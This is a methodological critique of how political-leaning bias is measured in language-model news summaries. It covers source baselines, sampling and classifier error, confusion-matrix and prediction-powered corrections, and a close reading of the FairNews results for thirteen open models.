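For most tests on balanced input, the most useful baseline is the source baseline, which is the same classifier's results for the source articles. Comparing the summaries with it shows whether the model changed the leaning of its material, a narrower question than the other baselines are used for. The comparison also cancels out some of the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly labels one neutral sentence in ten as right-leaning in both the articles and the summaries, it inflates the right-leaning share of both.

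The browser audit by Xia and colleagues shows how different this baseline can be from one third each. Their sample was close to balanced by outlet rating, but not by the LLM judge's labels:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By outlet rating | 4,874 (35%) | 4,701 (34%) | 4,202 (31%) |
| By the judge's label | 2,919 (21%) | 8,381 (61%) | 2,477 (18%) |

A system that copied every article word for word would add no bias, but its output would be 21% left, 61% centre and 18% right. Its equality gap would be 0.43, and it would fail the rule with the 0.8 tolerance because its left and right shares are both below 0.27. Its Wasserstein distance would be about 0.27 from equal thirds but 0 from the source baseline.

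The browsers' summaries were neutral even more often than the articles, so a one-third test would rate them as less fair than copying.

Other researchers should not reuse the figures of 21%, 61% and 18%, because they depend partly on the choice of outlets and on the judge. Xia and colleagues used scores from Media Bias/Fact Check and counted an outlet as left if it scored below −3.5. CNN, NBC News and the *Guardian* each scored −3.6, so three of the five left outlets only just qualified. The judge agreed with a human annotator on ideology 80% of the time in a sample of 25 articles and 75 summaries. A different classifier might find far fewer neutral articles.

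The source baseline has weaknesses too. If all three articles favour one side, a model that repeats their slant will pass, so it is worth publishing the source shares along with the model's to show whether the input was slanted. The classifier's errors may also differ between full articles and short summaries, in which case they won't cancel out. A summary that merges repeated facts will also have a smaller centre share than its sources, as in the example with 24 sentences.

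A researcher can reduce the last two problems by making artificial summaries from the sources. The researcher removes sentences that repeat a point, draws the same number at random from each article until the text is as long as a real summary, and classifies the result. Repeating the draw many times gives the shares to expect from a process with no political preference. The method works best with sentence shares, because a classifier may be unreliable on a whole text assembled from random sentences.

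Li and colleagues similarly used random sentences to put their Equal Coverage scores in context. On news articles labelled left, centre and right, random selections scored 0.078, where 0 is perfectly fair. GPT-3.5 also scored 0.078, and the other twelve language models they tested scored between 0.085 and 0.127. Every model looks unfair when compared with 0, but GPT-3.5 is no worse than random selection and some of the others are only slightly worse.

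Human-written summaries can provide another reference point. A researcher could run the classifier on a few hundred of the AllSides roundups that Lee and colleagues collected. If the classifier labels 30% of the sentences in those roundups left or right, a model whose summaries get the same result is doing about as well as professional writers who were trying to be neutral.

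## Estimating the proportions: sampling error and classifier error

The leaning proportions from a test are estimates, subject to two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because the test covers only some of the events a model could summarise. Classifier error arises because the classifier mislabels some of the summaries. Adding events reduces sampling error but not classifier error, so a very large test with a poor classifier gives a precise but inaccurate estimate.

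### How far the shares move by chance

Suppose a model's summaries really are one third left, one third centre and one third right, the classifier makes no mistakes, and each event yields one label. With 75 events, the researcher will rarely get exactly 25 of each. The standard error is the typical size of the miss:

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of events) = √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.054

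About 95% of the time, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or between 0.23 and 0.44 here. A model with 42% right-leaning outputs on 75 events could therefore be perfectly even. Narrowing the range to ±5 percentage points would take about 340 events, nearly twice as many as FairNews contains.

The gap between the left and right shares is less certain than either share alone, because a summary that switches from left to right changes both. If the true shares are equal, the gap has a standard error of 0.094, so in about 95% of samples neither side would lead by more than 18 percentage points.

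Counting sentences produces more labels, but they carry less information than their number suggests. Seventy-five summaries of ten sentences each yield 750 labels, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.017 if all 750 are independent. They are not. If the right article in a set has most of the good quotations, several sentences in that summary will probably lean right together. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, and multiply the square of the standard error by:

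1 + (sentences per summary − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8 and the standard error rises to 0.029. The 750 sentences then give about the same precision as 270 independent ones. If all the sentences within each summary had the same label, ρ would be 1 and the 750 sentences would give the same precision as 75 independent ones.

The researcher doesn't need to know ρ to get a realistic range. A method called the bootstrap estimates it by redrawing the data:

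1. List the events, each with all of its labelled sentences.
2. Draw 75 events at random from the list, allowing repeats, so that some events come up twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the three shares from the events drawn.
4. Do this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole events keeps similar sentences together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the same with scientific papers. After OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had labelled pairs of review comments as similar or not, the study redrew 82 papers, along with all of their pairs, in each of 10,000 rounds. A comparison of two models should use the same events for both in each round. Fiedler (2026) recommends this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* for any comparison on shared test items.

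### Repeated summaries and many models

The model also adds some randomness. Huang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt gives a different summary each time. For most of their study, they generated four summaries per event, one for each article order, and averaged the results.

Generating several summaries of each event averages out the model's randomness but not the variation due to which events are in the test. If each source accounts for half of the variance when every event gets one label, four summaries per event would reduce the standard error from 0.054 to 0.043, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.038. A researcher who treated the 300 summaries as 300 separate events would calculate a standard error of 0.027, which is much too small. Repeats are still useful because they also show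 how often the label for the same event changes from one run to the next.

Testing more models increases the chance of a false alarm. If thirteen models were all perfectly even and their results were independent, the probability that at least one right share fell outside the 95% range would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The highest of the thirteen right shares would be about 0.42 on average, so a study's most extreme model is a poor choice for its headline result. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of models. With thirteen models and 75 events, it widens the range from 0.23–0.44 to 0.18–0.49.

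The results are not independent, because every model summarises the same events. If those events happen to give the political right better material, all thirteen models may lean right together. The same classifier also scores every model, so its errors affect all the results.

### A skew that comes from the classifier

Here is the confusion matrix of an invented classifier, with each row given as shares.

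| Readers' label | Classifier: left | Classifier: centre | Classifier: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Centre | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The classifier recognises right-leaning texts well but centre texts poorly. It labels 30% of left-leaning texts, 50% of centre texts and 80% of right-leaning texts as right-leaning. If a model's output is exactly one third of each, the reported right-leaning share is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.35 for left and 0.12 for centre. The model appears to lean right and neglect the centre, but the skew comes entirely from classifier error. Even if every summary were centre, the reported centre share would be only 0.20.

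This classifier gives the correct shares only when the texts are 29% left, 8% centre and 63% right. The error grows as the true shares move further from that mix.

Quantification is the study of how to estimate the share of each class in a collection. In this field, simply counting a classifier's labels is called "classify and count". *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) explains that this method can be expected to do worse the more the new texts differ from the training data. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) describes how findings like this led researchers to treat quantification as a task of its own rather than a by-product of classification.

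The problem is older than text classifiers. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the fraction of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the fraction of healthy people who test negative. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 48% of people test positive, the true share of sick people is 0.18 ÷ 0.60, or 30%.

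Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, made a similar argument about text. Social scientists usually want to know what proportion of documents falls into each category, and a method that labels most documents correctly can still get the proportions badly wrong. Their method estimates the proportions without labelling each document individually. It measures how often combinations of words occur in hand-labelled documents from each category, then finds the mix of categories that best reproduces the frequencies in the unlabelled documents.

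### Inverting the matrix

With three classes, the adjustment needs the whole confusion matrix. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe this version for any number of categories. Each reported share is a sum of contributions from the three true classes:

reported left = 0.60 × left + 0.30 × centre + 0.15 × right

reported centre = 0.10 × left + 0.20 × centre + 0.05 × right

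The true shares add up to one, so the researcher can replace "right" with 1 − left − centre and solve for the other two. For this matrix, the solution is:

left = (reported left − reported centre − 0.10) ÷ 0.40

centre = (reported centre − 0.05 − 0.05 × left) ÷ 0.15

The table applies the correction to the even output and to the shares from FairNews for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The matrix is invented, so the corrected figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for these models.

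| | Reported left / centre / right | Corrected left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|
| Even output | 0.350 / 0.117 / 0.533 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 / 0.093 / 0.656 | 0.145 / 0.238 / 0.617 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.392 / 0.068 / 0.540 | 0.560 / −0.067 / 0.507 |

The Gemma row still shows a lean to the right after the correction, but the centre share is about 10 percentage points below one third rather than 24.

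The Llama row has a negative centre share, which is impossible. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A negative share is therefore a sign that the matrix does not fit the texts, though in a small test it can also arise by chance. Even if none of the Llama summaries were centre, this classifier would label about 7.7% of them as centre, and the reported figure is 6.8%. That difference is less than one summary out of 75, but it would be hard to explain by chance across 5,000 independent labels. Setting the negative share to zero and rescaling the others would hide the possible mismatch and put left slightly ahead of right, reversing the reported order.

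Inverting the matrix also magnifies sampling error. If one of 75 summaries changes from a right label to a centre label, the corrected centre share rises by 0.10. In the Gemma row, the corrected right share has a standard error of 0.17, about three times that of the reported share. Its 95% range is 0.28 to 0.96, which includes one third. The evidence for a lead of right over left is slightly stronger, because the range for that lead, 6 to 88 percentage points, excludes zero.

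A researcher who only wants to test a baseline can apply the matrix to the baseline instead of inverting it. If the true shares are one third each, 75 labels from this classifier should give a centre share between 0.04 and 0.19 and a right share between 0.42 and 0.65. The reported centre share of 0.093 is within its range, and the reported right share of 0.656 is just above its range.

All of these ranges treat the matrix as exactly known, but it is estimated from a limited number of human labels. If readers identified 50 centre texts, the 0.20 in the middle of the matrix has a standard error of 0.057. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes this uncertainty in its bootstrap. GPT-5.4 had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and each bootstrap round simulated new error rates from samples of those sizes before applying the correction.

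### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on a model's summaries as on the texts used to build the matrix. The mix of left, centre and right can differ between the two collections as long as the rows of the matrix stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues note that the length or style of a text can break this assumption.

A confusion matrix estimated from human-written news will probably not match the classifier's error rates on model-written summaries. Left-leaning articles include strongly opinionated columns, whereas a left-leaning summary may differ from a balanced one by a single quotation. A classifier that correctly identifies 60% of left-leaning articles may therefore identify a much smaller share of left-leaning summaries.

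Small differences between the classifier's error rates on news articles and on model summaries can distort the corrected shares. Suppose the invented classifier labels centre summaries as centre at a rate of 0.10 and as right at a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.20 and 0.50 for centre news articles. It would then label a set of summaries split evenly among left, centre and right as 0.35 left, 0.08 centre and 0.57 right. Correcting these shares with the matrix from news articles gives 0.42 left, 0.08 centre and 0.50 right, so the balanced set still appears to have almost no centre.

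A classifier's error rates can also differ between the models whose outputs it labels. Fiedler had LLM judges mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both of which are also in FairNews. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed Qwen's false lead, but the 95% range for Gemma then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

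Marking biology answers differs from judging political leaning, but the same thing could easily happen with summaries, since their length and style vary by model. In FairNews, average summary length ranged from about 250 words for the smallest Gemma model to about 400 for Llama 3 8B. Correcting each model's results with its own matrix avoids this, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest separate matrices for short and long texts.

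Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, report that estimating proportions directly, without classifying each text, can also be inaccurate when the meaning of language changes between the labelled texts and the new ones. Their revised method did substantially better across 73 datasets.

### Combining human and machine labels

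Once people have labelled a random sample of a model's summaries, the researcher can use those labels without a matrix. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that starts from the machine's share and adds the average difference between human and machine labels:

estimate = machine share on the unread summaries + (human share − machine share on the sample)

Suppose a classifier labels 53% of 1,000 summaries as right-leaning. Raters then label another 200 summaries, chosen at random from the same model's output. They label 36% of these as right-leaning, while the classifier labels 54% of them as right-leaning. The estimated proportion of right-leaning summaries is 0.53 + 0.36 − 0.54, or 0.35. The same calculation gives the proportions for left and centre.

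In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* tested, ranges calculated from machine labels alone missed the true value. The combined method does not require the machine to be accurate, but an inaccurate machine makes the estimate noisier. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, which the method chooses from the data:

estimate = human share + λ × (machine share on the unread summaries − machine share on the sample)

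When λ is 1, this is the original method. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the machine.

The table gives the standard error of each approach's estimate of the right-leaning share, calculated from the usual large-sample formulas. It assumes that each of the three classes truly makes up one third of the outputs, and that there are 200 human labels and 1,000 further machine labels, one per event. The better classifier labels 90% of each class correctly and splits its errors evenly between the other two classes.

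| Method | Invented classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Inverted matrix | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| PPI++ | 0.031 | 0.021 |

With the invented classifier, inverting the matrix is far worse than using the human labels alone, and even PPI++ is barely better. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the proportion of the variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain. For the share of right-leaning outputs, R² is 0.14 with the invented classifier and 0.72 with the better one.

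Work on LLM judges has found the same limits. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared using human labels to check a model's answers directly with using them to measure a judge's errors and correct its results. Correcting the judge's results needed fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs on a set of text questions, and for none on a set of questions with images. The comparison left out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure the errors. The formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although one succeeded on an easier task. Classifiers of political leaning have mostly scored well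 below 85% on unfamiliar text.

Researchers disagree about which correction is the better default. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples if the human-labelled texts are a random sample of the texts under study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the labelled texts contain a different mix of classes from the texts under study. That advantage matters to researchers who have to reuse old labels, but PPI++ is the better choice for those who can draw a fresh random sample of each model's summaries.

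Summaries can have different chances of being selected for human checking. If centre labels are rare, raters might check half of the summaries with a centre label and a tenth of the rest. Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), accounts for this by dividing each human correction by that summary's probability of selection. A correction to a summary with a centre label then counts twice, and a correction to any other summary counts ten times. Across 18 text-labelling tasks, the method had low bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Like all of these methods, it depends on accurate human labels.

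For a test the size of FairNews, the simplest option may be to replace the classifier with human raters. Thirteen models and 75 events make 975 summaries. If three raters each spend two minutes on every summary, the work takes just under 100 hours in total. The shares would then have no classifier error, though each would still have a standard error of about 0.054 because there are only 75 events.

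## Reading a skew: thirteen models on balanced news

The leaning proportions that Huang and colleagues published for balanced input are the classifier's raw results, with no correction for its errors and no margin for chance. The table lists the models from the largest right share to the smallest:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.303 | 0.072 | 0.625 |
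| Llama 3 3B | 0.374 | 0.062 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.392 | 0.068 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.456 | 0.055 | 0.489 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.440 | 0.082 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 |
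| Gemma 3 1B | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.108 | 0.517 |

Centre has the smallest share in all thirteen models. Right has the largest share in ten and left in the other three, although in Qwen 2.5 3B left leads by less than one percentage point. The average model's centre share is about a third of the uniform baseline, and its right share is one and a half times the baseline.

The Qwen models are the most left-leaning of the three families, as Huang and colleagues say, but the left has a clear lead in only the smallest one. The two sides are almost even in the next three, and the right leads by 25 percentage points in the largest.

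### Prompt, settings and models

Huang and colleagues used their basic prompt, which does not mention balance, and gave the models the articles in random order. All thirteen models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

In the "Llama 3" family, the 1B and 3B models are version 3.2, the 8B model is 3.1 and the 70B model is 3.3. A difference between the 8B and 70B models could therefore come from the release rather than the size. Huang and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude because of the cost. None of the thirteen models came out in 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

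The settings could also affect the wording. At each step, a model chose its next token at a temperature of 0.7 from the most likely candidates, which together had 95% of the probability. A penalty discouraged repetition, and another rule stopped the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens. Huang and colleagues used Hugging Face's implementations of the models, which normally apply this rule to the prompt as well. If they did so here, the models could not copy any three-token phrase from the articles, such as "the minimum wage", and had to find other words. Rerunning a few events without the rule would show whether it changes the labels.

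Summaries could be between 100 and 512 tokens long. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 512 tokens is just under 400 words, about the average length of Llama 3 8B's summaries. Many of them were probably cut off at the limit, so the model's proportions don't include any text that would have come after it.

The study does not state what the proportions measure, but they are probably shares of sentences or average confidence scores. It also does not give the exact number of balanced events, which is from 75 to 89.

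Huang and colleagues also do not report a source baseline for political leaning. They did compare the sentiment of the summaries with that of the articles, and found the summaries slightly less neutral. Running the political classifier on the same articles would have taken little extra work. Without that baseline, the low centre shares are hard to interpret.

### A shortage that every model shares

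Models of every family and size under-represent the centre, which Huang and colleagues call a polarisation bias. They suggest that the cause is something the models have in common, possibly their training text or the task of summarising itself.

But the thirteen models also share a classifier. If it rarely assigns the centre label, all of them will appear to underrepresent the centre, as happened with the perfectly even set of summaries in the invented confusion matrix.

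*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* offers some evidence of such a tilt, because it used the FairNews classifier on about 22,000 human-written BBC and *Guardian* articles related to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. To fit the classifier's length limit, the study split each article into overlapping passages and took the most common label. Two language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, labelled the same articles. The ranges in the table cover four groups of articles from each outlet, from before and during each war.

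| Outlet and labeller | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian*, FairNews classifier | 32–48% | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| *Guardian*, DeepSeek | 49–69% | 20–43% | 8–15% |
| *Guardian*, Gemini | 10–33% | 60–87% | 3–10% |
| BBC, FairNews classifier | 12–19% | 36–42% | 40–46% |
| BBC, DeepSeek | 22–49% | 35–64% | 13–24% |
| BBC, Gemini | 6–12% | 81–89% | 4–8% |

The FairNews classifier labelled more *Guardian* articles right than left in three of the four groups, although most ratings place the paper on the left. No language model had summarised these articles, yet the results resemble the FairNews averages, with a small centre share and a large right share.

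The classifier was trained on American news and may be less accurate on British war reporting. Nobody labelled the articles by hand, so it is unclear which of the three labellers was most accurate. The comparison does show that this classifier can label few articles as centre even when they are ordinary journalism.

Huang and colleagues also compared political and non-political events. An accurate classifier should label nearly all of a non-political summary centre, so the summary's equality gap (the largest share minus the smallest) should be close to 1. For most models, the gap differed by only 2–8% between the two kinds of event, and the average across all events was between 0.48 and 0.61. The classifier therefore seems to have found left or right leanings in many sentences about non-political events. A summary labelled mostly centre could still have a gap of 0.6, so it would help to publish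 the separate left, centre and right proportions for these events.

The second comparison is between balanced input and all 181 events, many of which have extra left articles. Most models had larger equality gaps on the balanced input, though the gaps should be smaller there if the classifier is accurate and the summaries are faithful. A tilt to the right in either the classifier or the models would explain this, since the extra left articles would partly offset it.

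Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study as agreeing with them, but it supports only part of their conclusion. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, used 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now several generations old, wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one of each article. The researchers then trained one classifier to distinguish the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to distinguish them from the pro-Republican ones. Their index is the difference in accuracy:

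index = accuracy on default versus Democratic − accuracy on default versus Republican

If the first classifier is right 60% of the time and the second 67%, the index is −7 percentage points, and the default summaries are more like the Democratic ones. The strongest results were −9.49 points for guns and −6.14 for healthcare.

Vijay and colleagues also found that default summaries leaned politically, but toward the Democrats, whereas most FairNews models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning output. Their method has no centre class, so it cannot detect a shortage of centrist output. They also collected articles through Google News without balancing the outlets, so the lean could have come from the articles. It could also have appeared because the models wrote pro-Republican summaries in a more distinctive style, which would make those easier to tell apart from the default ones.

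Studies with LLM judges tend to find too much centre rather than too little, as Kennedy and colleagues did. "Centre" means something different for LLM judges than for the FairNews classifier. Xia and colleagues told their judge to count articles with no ideological bias as centre, and one of Wang and colleagues' prompts also counts text that balances both sides. The FairNews classifier probably learned the label from articles that AllSides rates as centre. An even-handed summary clearly fits the judges' definition, but the classifier's training data may not have included any text like it. The classifier could therefore rate a set of summaries as polarised while a judge rates nearly all of them as centre.

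### Other explanations and how to check them

Classifier tilt is the most obvious alternative to polarised models, but it is not the only one. The explanations can also be true together.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier tilt | The same shortage of centre in every model and in human-written text | Classify the source articles and the AllSides roundups |
| Selection | More of the summary comes from one side's article | Match each sentence to the article that supports it |
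| Framing | The label changes when the wording does, even if the facts stay the same | Rewrite sentences in plain words and classify them again |
| Length | The summary leans toward the longest article, or short summaries have more centre | Group events by which article is longest, and cut all summaries to one length |
| Topic | All models lean the same way on the same kind of story | Report the shares by topic and by the party of the main figures |

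**Selection.** On average, the models kept 7–10% of the people, organisations and places named in the articles. In Huang and colleagues' example about the jailing of Paul Manafort, the articles name 74, and the two summaries mention 8 and 13. Cuts this large could easily remove one side's voices, but the published figures do not show whose names were kept. The researchers could find out from data they already have by calculating the share kept from each source article.

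Li and colleagues' Coverage Parity measure tests whether a collection of summaries consistently favours some groups, while their Equal Coverage measure scores a single summary. Almost all of the thirteen models they tested over-represented some groups. Neither measure needs a left, centre or right label for the summary, so bias in the FairNews classifier could not affect them. If Coverage Parity showed no favoured group and the classifier still reported 65% right-leaning, selection would be unlikely to explain the skew.

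The two summaries of the Manafort story changed the tone in opposite directions. One described Rudy Giuliani as launching an "inflammatory attack" and called the Russia investigation "controversial". Only 10% of its sentences were neutral, compared with 38% in the articles. The other softened Giuliani's remark about jailing people who try to kill witnesses into a statement that Manafort's actions did not justify prison, and 44% of its sentences were neutral. In each summary, most sentences were labeled right-leaning, so harsher language alone cannot explain the label.

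Models with more neutral sentiment tended to have a higher centre share (a correlation of 0.66, or 0.50 without Qwen 2.5 72B). This fits the idea that emotional wording makes a model's outputs less likely to be labelled centre. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only thirteen models and the sentiment figures cover all events, not just the balanced ones.

In *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, Lei and Huang (2025) separate framing from selection before the model writes anything. They build a graph of the events in several articles and the relations between them, then use it to guide the model toward a neutral summary. A researcher could also use such a graph to check which side's events a summary omits and which it links differently.

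Article length and summary length could each cause a skew. If the right-leaning article is usually the longest in the balanced sets, all thirteen models may lean right for that reason alone. If length is the cause, the lean should reverse for events where the left-leaning article is longest.

A short summary may consist mostly of basic facts. Gemma 3 1B wrote the shortest summaries and has the second-highest centre share. Qwen 2.5 72B has the highest, and its summaries were shorter than those of some smaller Qwen models. Llama 3 8B wrote some of the longest summaries and has a centre share of only 0.068. Comparing only the first eight sentences of every summary would show how much of the difference in centre share remains.

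**Topic.** The articles in FairNews date from 2020 or earlier, and the study's main example is about the Trump administration. When Republicans hold office, much of the news is about them, so a faithful summary will quote them often. A classifier that labels their statements as right-leaning will then find a right skew in every model. Running the models on events from a period of Democratic government would be a good test of this explanation.

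Events can also change the classifier's results for a single outlet. In the study of British news, the classifier labelled 32% of the *Guardian*'s coverage of Israel and the Palestinians as right before the October 2023 attack and 46% afterwards. The newspaper may have changed its approach, but war reporting also uses more military and security vocabulary, which a classifier trained on American politics could label as right.

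### Comparing one model with another

Differences between models are safer to interpret than distances from one third. All thirteen models summarised the same events, and the same classifier labelled the results. If the classifier's error rates are the same for every model, two models with the same true proportions will get the same reported proportions, even if the classifier tilts both to the right. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, for example, the main comparisons held with every judge, although the judges' leanings differed.

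Suppose the proportions are sentence shares from 75 summaries of ten sentences each, with the moderate similarity within summaries assumed earlier (ρ = 0.2). If we treat two models' right shares as independent, they would need to differ by about 8 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If we pick the largest difference among all 78 possible pairs, it would need to be about 15 points.

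By that standard, the four Llama models are indistinguishable on right share, since they differ by at most 7 points. The three middle Qwen models are also indistinguishable. Gemma 3 27B differs from Gemma 3 1B (by 28 points) and from Qwen 2.5 1.5B (by 26 points) by too much to attribute to chance.

We can therefore reasonably conclude that the classifier scores Gemma 3 27B's summaries as further right than Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. It is less certain that a reader would agree, because the classifier may make more errors on one model's writing than on the other's. A separate confusion matrix for each model would show whether it does. Researchers who can make only two matrices could start with the models at opposite ends of the table.

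### When the measures disagree

Huang and colleagues' measures rank the models very differently. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from the balanced input. The last two are averages over all events and four article orders, so they don't match the first two exactly.

| Model | Centre share | Gap between overall shares | Average gap per summary | Ratio fairness distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
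| Gemma 3 1B | 0.211 | 0.203 | 0.538 | 0.425 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.072 | 0.553 | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.093 | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0.517 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.223 | 0.288 | 0.496 | 0.589 |

Qwen 2.5 72B has the highest centre share of all thirteen models and the second-lowest average gap per summary, but the worst ratio fairness. Gemma 3 4B has the best ratio fairness and the second-highest right share.

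This may be because ratio fairness uses confidence scores. With balanced input, any confident label, even a centre one, counts against a model, so Qwen 2.5 72B may simply write summaries that the classifier labels with higher confidence. The raw confidence scores would show whether it does.

Gemma 3 1B's overall left and right shares are nearly equal, with the smallest gap of any model, but its average summary has a gap of 0.538. This is probably because some of its summaries lean left and others lean right, which cancels out in the total. Gemma 3 27B has almost the same gap in its overall shares as in its average summary, so most of its summaries probably lean the same way. Either model could serve someone who reads a single summary equally poorly, but only Gemma 3 27B would push a regular reader in one direction.

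Chance alone would also produce an average gap per summary well above zero. If each sentence were independently left, centre or right with equal probability, a model's ten-sentence summaries would have an average gap of about 0.31. Compared with that baseline, Qwen 2.5 72B's 0.496 is still uneven, but less so than when compared with zero.

### Article order

Huang and colleagues ran every model with the articles in random order and then with a left, a centre or a right article first. They compared each of the three fixed orders with the random one on five measures for thirteen models, a total of 195 tests. None of the differences was statistically significant and the average effect was very small (0.061 standard deviations), so they concluded that order does not matter.

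The conclusion may be right, but these tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even if order has no effect, about ten of the 195 tests should give p-values below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and none did. The tests may have treated the four runs as if they covered different events. If so, differences between events would hide any small effect of order. Comparing the same event under two orders would remove those differences.

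The measures also cannot detect the most plausible effect of article order, which is that summaries lean toward the article that comes first. Suppose a model's summaries are 60% left, 20% centre and 20% right when the left article comes first, and 20% left, 20% centre and 60% right when the right article does. The equality gap is 0.40 in both cases, and ratio fairness would not change either when the input is balanced. The left and right shares for each order would show the effect.

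### Model size

The main claim of *When Bigger Isn't Better* is that medium-sized models are the fairest. This claim rests largely on radar charts of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where a larger area means a fairer model. The area depends partly on the order of the measures around the chart, and the measures count equally even though they give conflicting results.

The results are less consistent on individual measures. Among the Gemma models, the 12B has the smallest average equality gap, which fits the claim. In the Llama family, the smallest model has the smallest gap, and in the Qwen family, the largest does. On balanced input, the smallest Gemma model, the smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model have the highest centre shares in their families.

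The direction of the skew also varies with size. The right share rises at every step in the Qwen family, from 0.394 to 0.511. It is roughly flat for Llama, while for Gemma it jumps between the 1B and 4B models, then falls and rises again. The study's statistical analysis attributes 81–89% of the variation in each fairness measure to size and only 2–11% to family. But each family has a single model at each size, so "size" includes every other difference between two models, such as their training data and, for Llama, the release. The results do support the more modest claim that a larger model does not guarantee a more even summary.

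### Debiasing prompts

Huang and colleagues tested four prompts for reducing bias on the medium-sized models. In one, they asked for balance and a clear distinction between fact and opinion, and in another they gave the model the role of an unbiased assistant. A third, "structured" prompt listed steps, such as identifying different stakeholders' views and acknowledging one-sided articles. In the last, called Debias Reference, they supplied each article's publisher and its leaning and asked for proportional representation.

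The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvements, while the effect of the others depended on the model. Sentiment toward the people and organisations in the news hardly changed with any prompt. Entity coverage fell below the baseline in all three families, so outputs with a more balanced tone left out more of the people involved.

The prompts also differ. The structured prompt tells the model to note alternative views it can infer from an article, whereas Debias Reference forbids inferring missing perspectives. Debias Reference also gives the model publisher names, which can influence both summaries and labels.

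The Debias Reference prompt raised neutral sentiment the most but apparently lowered quality the most, as measured by ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap between a summary and its sources. These scores need checking before anyone relies on them. For seven of the thirteen models, the published score with this prompt is exactly 0.038 below the baseline in all four article orders, and separate runs with random word choice should not produce 28 identical differences.

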